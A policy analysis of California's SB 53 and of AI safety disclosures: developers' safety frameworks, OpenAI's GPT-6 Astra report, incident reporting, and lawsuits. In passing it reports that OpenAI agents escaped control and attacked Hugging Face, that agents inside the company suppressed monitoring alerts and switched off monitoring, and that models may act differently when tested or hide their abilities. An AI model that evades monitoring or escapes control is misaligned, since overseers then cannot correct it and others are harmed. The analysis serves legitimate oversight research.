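The sceptics' argument is also much stronger against disclosures meant for consumers than against those meant for experts. A patient signing a hospital form has a few minutes and no training, while an analyst who follows mining companies or an official who receives incident notices reads such documents for a living and can compare companies. Few people will choose a chatbot by reading its model report, but SB 53's incident notices and internal-use summaries go to a state office whose job includes reading them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's findings about confused consumers are weak evidence of how that office will perform.

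Expert readers still depend on what the company chooses to write. Cruise twice left out the most serious fact in its reports to a specialist regulator that already had the video. Experts also have to read what is disclosed. The mine-safety records were public before 2010, but mine owners improved safety further once the same records appeared in documents that investors already used.

### What carries over to AI

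Disclosure tended to work best when harm was frequent, people could measure it in common units, and someone with the power to act was watching. AI catastrophes don't meet any of these conditions.

| Disclosure | Frequency of the harm | Common measure | Who could act | What happened to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracking wells | Continual | Salt in water | States, local groups | Fell |
| Mine-safety records | Regular | Citations and injuries | Inspectors, investors | Fell |
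| Data-breach notices | Regular | Reports of identity theft | Victims, regulators | Probably fell slightly |
| Heart-surgery report cards | Regular | Deaths after surgery | Patients, insurers | Rose for sicker patients |
| Restaurant grades | Regular | Illnesses | Diners, inspectors | No clear change |
| AI safety frameworks and reports | No catastrophe so far | None agreed | Few, under a disclosure-only law | Unknown |

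These conditions do not guarantee success. Heart surgery met all three, and its report cards still harmed the sickest patients. But without frequent harm and a common measure, it is hard to tell whether a policy is working. Ho and colleagues ran into this problem when planning a randomized trial of restaurant grades around Seattle. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied so much by chance that even a 20 percent fall would have been hard to detect in the trial.

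Catastrophes are far rarer, so Congress could not use ten years without one to judge whether a disclosure law was working. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year and that the law halves it to 0.5 percent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90 percent (0.99^10) without the law and about 95 percent (0.995^10) with it.

A federal AI disclosure law would also leave researchers without much of a comparison group, because it would apply to every large developer at once. States adopted fracking and data-breach rules at different times, which let researchers study their effects. Differences between state AI laws would help only a little, because developers generally offer the same models across the country.

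Officials could instead count smaller events, such as thefts of model weights or cases in which a model evades its developer's control. Fracking spills and mining injuries are useful measures because they happen often enough to show a trend, and AI incidents may become common enough too. But reported incidents could fall because developers became safer, stopped looking for incidents, or described the same events differently. Even a real fall would not prove that the chance of a catastrophe had dropped by as much, since the precautions that prevent small accidents may do little against a model that hides what it can do.

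The successful laws also had modest effects. A 10 percent cut in pollution or injuries is worth having because the benefit recurs every year and people can recover from the remaining harm. The same proportional cut in catastrophic risk would leave nearly all of it in place. Even if AI disclosure matched the best fracking result, a 14 percent reduction, it would lower a 10 percent chance of catastrophe only to 8.6 percent.

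## How much do published safety frameworks and model reports tell an outsider?

Outsiders have to judge frontier AI developers mostly by the safety frameworks and model reports that the developers write themselves, whereas they could judge fracking companies by the salt in nearby rivers.

### What a safety framework contains

Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, but the structure is much the same. The company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It promises to test its models for those abilities and describes the safeguards it will use if a model has one.

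OpenAI, for example, sorts dangerous abilities into High and Critical levels. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. The model can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, without human help, "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

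An outsider can see from this what OpenAI is worried about. It is much harder to predict when OpenAI would put a model at that level, because the company does not define how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" one must be. Such vagueness is common. Frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk found in aviation and nuclear power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

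*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in older high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The authors found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do or to determine afterwards whether it had kept them. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted every leading practice already in use at one of the twelve would score 54 percent, so companies could choose to avoid much of the shortfall.

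That study came out just before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) covers revisions made before and after that date. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers and checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision would learn what had changed. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. For the other eight, the developers' accounts did not identify 64 percent of the material changes. If naming the general type of commitment that changed counts as identifying the change, the figure falls to 30 percent. Most of the changes to existing commitments weakened them.

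One of Zhu's examples is Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up research and development, which originally referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The revision dropped the factor of two and the baseline years, leaving "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In its announcement, DeepMind described its capability levels as "sharpened". In a similar case, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic made a biological and chemical threshold harder to reach and called this a clarification in its model report, although it called it a revision in the framework.

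SB 53 has not obviously helped. Under the strict count, the accounts left out 60 percent of changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show what the law did, but it might do little because the justification it requires for a material change can be general and need not list what the developer altered. A complete list is feasible, since Anthropic has published marked-up copies of five of its revisions, though not of its largest.

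Zhu's percentages are approximate. Versions of Claude, which Anthropic makes, helped with the coding, and no second person checked it. When other Claude models repeated part of the work, their labels often differed on whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change, but the overall rates moved by only a few percentage points.

### OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. It rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in the ability to improve AI. An outsider could check some of the report's claims much more fully than others.

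One of the cybersecurity tests, ExploitBench, is public. It contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and OpenAI reports that Astra got a full score. That score is hard for an outsider to check. OpenAI trains and filters the public version of Astra to refuse such work, so a researcher who repeated the test with an ordinary account would probably get a very different result. On a separate set of tasks that involved writing attack code, the standard version completed 2.4 percent and a version for vetted defenders completed 92 percent. OpenAI also warns that the ExploitBench score may be too high. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by using a different one that it already knew about.

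The best evidence for the Critical rating is an experiment that OpenAI ran in-house. Its experts told Astra to attack a widely used browser and gave it no further advice. After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. That copy lacked some of the browser's usual protections, so the experts asked for an attack on the official release, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI did not name the browser because users might still be running versions with the flaws.

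Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Whether a target is hardened is central to the definition of Critical. The two testers' results differ on this point, but a reader can't tell whether they meant the same thing by "hardened."

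In biology, OpenAI had to decide whether Astra was Critical, meaning that Astra could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or do all the engineering without human help. OpenAI used four indirect tests and chose a score on each that would suggest such an ability.

| Test | Astra's best score | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting how well variants of a viral shell package | 0.528 | 0.600 |
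| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which animal cells coronaviruses can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting mutations in a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra fell short on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical. Outsiders cannot rerun the last three tests, which use unpublished laboratory data. OpenAI has a good reason to keep the data private, because a model may have memorized the answers to a published test. The thresholds are a bigger problem. OpenAI calls its approach preliminary and admits that it was difficult to set thresholds for the last three tests. It relied on internal discussion, a survey of 14 outside experts and, for one test, a statistical baseline. Astra would have met the threshold for the first test if OpenAI had set it at 0.5 instead of 0.6, and a reader has little basis for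 deciding which number is right.

Outsiders mostly have to take OpenAI's word that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI published a summary of the internal report its leaders used when they approved the release. Four private organizations, which OpenAI doesn't name, tried to get around the safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. The result from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is more useful. It found that the safeguarded version refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2 percent for the previous model. About one in six still got an answer, although some of those answers may have been harmless.

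Outside testing only partly solves the problem, because OpenAI decides what access testers get and publishes its own summary of their findings. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, whoever runs it.

### How thorough are other reports?

The broadest comparison of what AI companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale. The researchers asked the companies to submit reports on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six, including Anthropic and xAI.

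The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers changed the criteria and made several of them stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. However, some companies did stop publishing facts they had previously disclosed. IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, scored 95, while xAI scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that the major developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. This fits the earlier argument that market pressure will not make developers reveal everything.

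A company can score low on the index without hiding catastrophic risks, because many of the criteria concern other matters, such as the sources of training data and the energy used in training. The findings on testing are more relevant here. Companies ran many tests on their leading models but often explained the methods too briefly for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so a reader cannot tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorized answers.

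Reports on tests for chemical and biological dangers had similar gaps in 2025. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for such reports, found that developers often failed to convey how limited and uncertain the tests were. Some published results only for models with safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

OpenAI's Astra report is better in this respect. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory problems, Astra scored 63 percent, well below OpenAI's threshold of 80 percent. But it had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. OpenAI published both figures and used the higher one. For the tests of Critical biological ability, it also reported results from a version of the model without the usual refusals.

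Other recent reports are harder to use on their own. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic based part of its risk assessment on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which it had rated as posing "very low alignment risk" (alignment risk is the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend). A reader therefore has to find the Fable 5 report and decide whether to believe it. In that report's summary, Anthropic first gave the risk as "low", then corrected it to "very low" after publication to match a later section. Outsiders could not tell from their own observations which rating was right.

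SB 53 requires developers that release a frontier model in California to publish something, but what they publish can still contain little detail. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law omits the testing disclosures in the broader bill that Newsom vetoed. California could ask for more when it implements the law. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces. More detail would make a bad test easier to spot but would not improve the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for organizing test results, warns that developers may present complete documentation as if it were proof of rigorous testing.

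### When developers report bad news

Developers sometimes publish findings they might have preferred to keep quiet. On 7 August 2026, almost four weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. In September, it confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model. OpenAI could probably have argued for the lower rating, since the definition's phrase "many hardened" systems is loose and Irregular's results offered some support.

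Anthropic likewise reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's alignment risk was very low but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. OpenAI has also reported faults in its own tests. It dropped one biology test partly because some versions of the model had inferred from a variable's name that each question had a single right answer. Less than three weeks after publishing the Astra report, it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted.

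These admissions are more credible than reassurances, because a company has less reason to invent them. But some do the company more harm than others. Calling a model dangerously capable may attract customers, but few would want one whose safeguards its maker calls inadequate. OpenAI's Critical rating came with a statement that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The rating is good evidence that the danger exists, but the risk of catastrophe depends on the safeguards, and outsiders are least able to check the statement about those.

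### Details that could help attackers

Developers reasonably object to publishing everything. A full account of how Astra broke into the browser could help criminals do the same before users installed a fix. OpenAI also withheld the scenarios it uses to plan for biological misuse, though it showed them to selected outside experts.

SB 53 lets developers redact such details if they justify doing so. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine state, industry and international schemes, finds that they generally let developers publish redacted or summarized frameworks.

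Developers could address most of the objection by redacting the details of an attack and publishing far more about their reasoning. Much of what outsiders lack would be of little use to an attacker. For example, knowing why OpenAI chose a threshold of 0.6, or which four organizations tested its safeguards, would not help anyone make a weapon.

Readers who know that a company removed a passage for security reasons still can't tell whether the passage supports the company's conclusion. An independent reviewer with the full text could, but a disclosure-only law would not give any reviewer the right to see it.

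## Who reads the disclosures, and what do they do with them?

Some readers of AI disclosures see material that the public does not, and some can make a developer change what it does, but few have both that access and that power.

| Reader | What it gets beyond public documents | What it can do about a danger |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident notices and internal-use summaries | Pass reports to other officials |
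| California Attorney General | Whistleblower reports, subpoenaed records | Sue the developer |
| US and UK testing institutes | Access to models, by agreement | Advise the developer |
| Legislators | Anonymized totals | Pass laws |
| Evaluators such as METR | Whatever access the developer grants | Advise the developer, publish findings |
| Watchdog groups and journalists | Leaks and interviews | Embarrass the developer |
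| Customers, insurers and investors | Whatever they can negotiate | Withhold business, cover or money |
| Rival developers | Very little | Copy or criticize |

### California's Office of Emergency Services

SB 53's confidential filings go to California's disaster agency, which coordinates the response to major emergencies and is replacing the state's 911 system. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that the law suddenly made this agency important to the governance of frontier AI. Developers file through a secure portal listed on the agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the public can report incidents through the same portal.

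An incident notice can be brief. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before the bill passed, lists the required contents: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The Office must review every notice a developer sends, but the committee's outline of its role doesn't include the power to demand test results or order a developer to stop.

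The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 included two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office to do this work, according to Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The Office would have 1,914 positions in total. The same proposal included three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for rescuing pets in evacuations. The stated purpose of the AI money was to set up the reporting channels, and it did not mention analyzing the reports. Legislators had no estimate of the Office's costs when they considered SB 53, because late amendments had changed the Office's role.

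Two people could read a small number of short notices closely, but they could not test a frontier model themselves. The Office may have expertise that the budget lines don't show. Michael Chen, a researcher on the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, now works at the Office, according to the author list in Ziosi et al.

The best-documented case involving the Office is from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone, although some cases in which a model deceives its developer also count.

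In November, an expert panel convened by Governor Newsom recommended that developers report more kinds of incidents, and within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A shorter deadline would help only if someone at the Office were ready to read the notice when it arrived.

### What the public never sees

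The public cannot read incident notices, summaries of internal-use risk, or whistleblowers' reports to the attorney general, because SB 53 exempts them from public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their assessments of internal-use risk. Legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers instead send confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, where only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

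This gap is large because a model can be dangerous before its release. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, and OpenAI was still testing them. A reader who waited for the model report would have learned about them too late.

In its yearly incident report, which starts in 2027, the Office will anonymize and combine the details. If the first report listed six incidents, a reader could not tell whether six developers had one each or one developer had all six, so the reader would not know which company to press for changes. The attorney general must send the Legislature and the Governor a similar summary of whistleblower reports.

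There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A notice may describe a security flaw that the developer has not yet fixed, and a whistleblower's report could reveal who wrote it. Developers may also be more candid in private. But outsiders can't check the Office's work without seeing what it received. If the Office overlooked an alarming notice, the public might find out only through a leak or after an accident.

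### Attorneys general

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue developers. The proposed budget gave his department $2.2 million and eight positions for SB 53 in the first year, compared with two positions for the Office of Emergency Services. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes this as the first state lawsuit over the attacks and reports that several other attorneys general are investigating.

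Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If so, someone who read everything OpenAI published would have learned of about a third of them.

Even an official with legal power had trouble learning about the rest. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe all the incidents in detail. In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had engaged constructively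 with the attorney general and that every major AI laboratory had the same problem. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta drew some of his evidence from OpenAI's own publications. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cites an OpenAI report from early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. He also cites OpenAI's later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. This is the clearest case so far of a powerful reader using a frontier developer's disclosures against it. But he acted after the attack, and NPR describes many of the disclosures as voluntary.

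Bonta sued under California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The FRONTIER Act's original preemption clause would leave generally applicable laws in place, so a similar lawsuit would probably still be possible. However, California could lose its confidential filings, and its attorney general might then learn of fewer incidents and have less reason to investigate.

### Testing institutes

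The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute employ specialists who can test models themselves. In 2025 the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff.

That year, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. Together, they could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of them led to fixes.

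Both institutes got these good results by testing OpenAI's systems with the company's permission, not by reading a model report. A disclosure-only law would still let developers refuse such testing.

A federal law could still send incident notices to a more expert reader than California's disaster agency. If Congress sent them to the Commerce Department, as Moran's bill would, CAISI would be the obvious office to analyze them. It would need money and staff, and someone else would have to act on its advice.

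### Legislators

In August 2025, sixty UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a safety promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without a model report, then published a short one about three weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

Google published safety reports when it released Gemini 3 Pro that November. The letter may have helped, but by then Google had also agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and SB 53 was about to take effect. The letter is better evidence that legislators can notice a missing report than that they can make a company write a good one.

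State legislators can read the public documents, and California's will also get the anonymized totals. Those totals could show that incidents are increasing, which might help the case for a new law. They would be much less useful for writing one, because a legislator deciding whether to require a particular safeguard needs to know what went wrong in each case.

### Evaluators, watchdogs and journalists

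METR and similar groups have the expertise to question a developer's claims, but they need the developer's permission to see most of the evidence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reports. They still publish bad news, and METR's investigation gave outsiders a much fuller account of the Hugging Face attack. But an evaluator worried about losing future access has a reason to soften its conclusions.

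Watchdog groups can grade developers without asking permission, because they work from what developers publish. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, graded seven companies in its AI Safety Index. The highest grade was Anthropic's C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as humans. That month SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how companies manage risk, gave no developer more than 35 percent. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower than in its first ratings, in October 2024.

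Any change in conduct is hard to attribute to these scores. The top grade in the Future of Life Institute's next edition, that December, was still a C+. After three editions of the transparency index, only three of the 13 companies it covered regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). A developer that improves may be responding to a new law, a customer or its own staff. Grades also combine many practices, so a company can raise its score by publishing a missing policy while leaving a dangerous practice unchanged.

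Specific discoveries seem to have had more effect than grades. According to Reuters, AI companies disclosed some of their agents' breakouts only after independent researchers found them. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to be more open about such behavior and published a framework for disclosing it. Evidence that a company's agents entered someone else's computers is much harder to dismiss as opinion than a C+. The Midas Project, another watchdog, has also specifically accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework.

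Journalists can bring such findings to a much larger audience. Pho wrote in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the state's AI safety law had missed the first large attack by a developer's own agents. But news organizations depend heavily on researchers, leaks and court filings, and few could have checked OpenAI's technical account of that attack.

### Customers, insurers, investors and rivals

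Large customers could demand better safety practices in their contracts, and some employ people who understand model reports. The U.S. Department of Defense has both the leverage and the expertise, but in July 2025 it awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, less than a week after xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model report. Investors put $20 billion into xAI in January 2026, about a month after it scored 14 out of 100 in the transparency index. They may have read the criticism and decided that xAI's prospects mattered more.

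Insurers have a stronger reason to read about accidents, since they pay for them, but they can refuse to cover the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An insurer with such an exclusion has little reason to study a developer's safeguards or to charge careful developers less.

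Rival developers understand the disclosures best. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a report, and xAI published one in August 2025. The criticism may have contributed to xAI's decision to publish, but xAI did not delay the model.

Rivals can also use what they learn to justify weaker safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, and to publicly acknowledge any adjustment. Even so, a competitor's disclosure that it had weak safeguards could lead OpenAI to weaken its own.

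### Are a few expert readers enough?

Some supporters of SB 53's approach worry that nobody will use the filings. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for choosing disclosure over technical mandates, but warns that reporting could become a formality. Large developers must send regular summaries of their internal-use assessments even if little has changed, and an important warning could get lost among routine summaries. It considers the filings valuable only if the Office analyzes them and shares what it learns. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the California Report, told CalMatters that SB 53's effect would depend heavily on the agencies in charge and their resources.

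Defenders of disclosure can reply that it needs only a few expert readers with the power to act. The "trust but verify" case for SB 53 is similar. Ziosi and colleagues say that how incident reports are sorted by urgency is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

The number of readers matters little. One official who understands a warning and can stop a dangerous test is more useful than many people who skim a model report. California does not yet have such an official. Its Office of Emergency Services receives the filings but has few staff to review them, and its attorney general has legal power but may need months to obtain the facts. The federal CAISI has technical expertise but no authority over developers.

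These offices could work together. SB 53 lets the Office and the attorney general send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. But they would have to act quickly. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and California sued four months later. According to the California Attorney General's account of the company's claims, OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, so no reader of OpenAI's disclosures could have stopped that attack while it was happening.

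## Can a developer be held to what it publishes?

A safety framework contains promises as well as information. A disclosure law can therefore bind a developer indirectly, as SB 53 does, by requiring it to keep the promises it chose to make and to tell the truth about whether it has kept them.

### SB 53's penalties

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so departing from the framework violates state law. It also bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers are also barred from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

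The California Legislature excused false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must be met, so a company that sincerely repeats an unchecked safety claim could still be in breach. The exception covers only statements, so a developer that breaks its framework through an honest misreading is still in breach, although a court could set a lower penalty because the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

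A large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its own framework, makes a false statement, omits a required document or fails to report an incident. Legislators lowered the maximum from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill and added the good-faith exception to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Frontier developers with yearly revenue of $500 million or less face no penalty under SB 53, even for false statements. For any company that can be fined, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of yearly revenue.

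Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53. A rival, customer or victim has no right to sue over a breach, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) points out. If the attorney general doesn't hear of a broken promise or decides not to act on it, nobody else can enforce the law.

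### Promises with no minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in November 2025 that SB 53 would be "woefully inadequate as a federal framework". ARI objected that the law sets no standard for what a developer's framework must achieve. A company could write that it considers catastrophic risk unimportant and will do almost nothing about it, and it would comply with that framework by doing almost nothing. SB 53 itself would not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk, even if the developer found that risk in a model already in use.

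ARI also objects that nobody systematically checks whether developers keep their promises, so the attorney general has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and his own suspicions. It expects him to catch only fairly egregious cases. A developer can also drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version of its framework.

The first two objections describe the statute accurately. According to the Assembly committee's own analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the risk. The third needs a qualification, because developers must publish and justify material changes within 30 days, so readers at least learn that the framework has changed. But nobody has to approve the change, and the 30 days seem to run from the date of the change, so a developer might argue that it could change its framework, release a model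 under the new terms and publish those terms weeks later.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The law had been in force for little more than a month, and he added that it was too soon to judge its effects. ARI would reply that a weak state law does less damage than a weak federal one. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can fix its own laws, whereas Congress can take years to amend a law even when most members agree that it should.

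### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped one of the industry's best-known promises, a commitment in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor gave the motive in its headline, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

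The condition about a lead reflects a serious argument against pausing alone. If one developer stops while close rivals continue, it loses its position and a dangerous model arrives at about the same time, perhaps from a less careful company. But the condition also means that the pledge lapses in a close race, when a developer is under the most pressure to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

SB 53 gave California no power to prevent the change. If the Responsible Scaling Policy counts as Anthropic's framework under the law, Anthropic had to publish the new text with a justification, and after that it had to follow only the new text. If it had broken the old pledge while that was still in force, the attorney general could have sued. So under SB 53 the state can punish a developer for breaking a promise, but not for withdrawing it first. Requiring publication still has some value, because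 a public withdrawal warns everyone who was relying on the pledge.

### The complaints against OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group said the framework required safeguards to stop a model at that level from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not seem to have put them in place.

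*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied any violation. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the model report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy.

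Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, replied that he did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted the claim about autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks without help. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests.

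A court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework had meant before the release. Good faith would help OpenAI defend its statements, but the exception would not excuse leaving out safeguards that the framework required. Even if the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the attorney general would need enough evidence about the model's autonomy to challenge the company's experts. The developer writes the framework and benefits at each stage if the wording is vague.

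In September the Midas Project made a simpler accusation, described in Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026). OpenAI had published a second document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, under which it would give every new model a risk level from one to three in each of four categories:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
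- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

The Midas Project found no such levels in the model reports for a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was complying with the law. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. It described the newer document as explaining how its practices meet regulatory requirements. But the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project, so it may not cover everything OpenAI promised in the newer document.

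This complaint is less open to interpretation, because anyone can search a model report for a risk level. OpenAI might argue that it promised to assign the levels, not to publish them, but SB 53 separately requires large developers to summarize in their model reports the assessments they made under their frameworks, along with the results.

OpenAI might not have to pay much if the state won. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court counted one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. If it counted one for every missing level, the maximum would be $12 million.

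As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no public enforcement action under SB 53, over these complaints or anything else. The attorney general has not necessarily rejected the complaints. In February, his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, Nolan reports. It has since been adding in-house expertise through a new AI oversight program, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

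### Other ways to sue

SB 53 leaves existing legal rights and remedies in place, so a developer's published promises can also become evidence in lawsuits under other laws.

| Legal route | Who can sue | What they must show | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | A broken framework, false statement, or missing document or report | Up to $1 million per violation |
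| Consumer protection | Mainly state attorneys general | Unfair or deceptive conduct | Penalties, court orders, sometimes profits |
| Negligence | People who suffered harm | Lack of reasonable care that caused the harm | Compensation |
| Securities fraud | Investors and federal regulators | A false statement that mattered to investors, made knowingly or recklessly | Investors' losses, penalties |
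| Retaliation | Employees who reported a danger | That the report contributed to their punishment | Court orders, legal fees |

State attorneys general have made the most use of consumer-protection law. According to PPC Land (2026), on 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT on ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The Associated Press reports that by November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to chatbot users.

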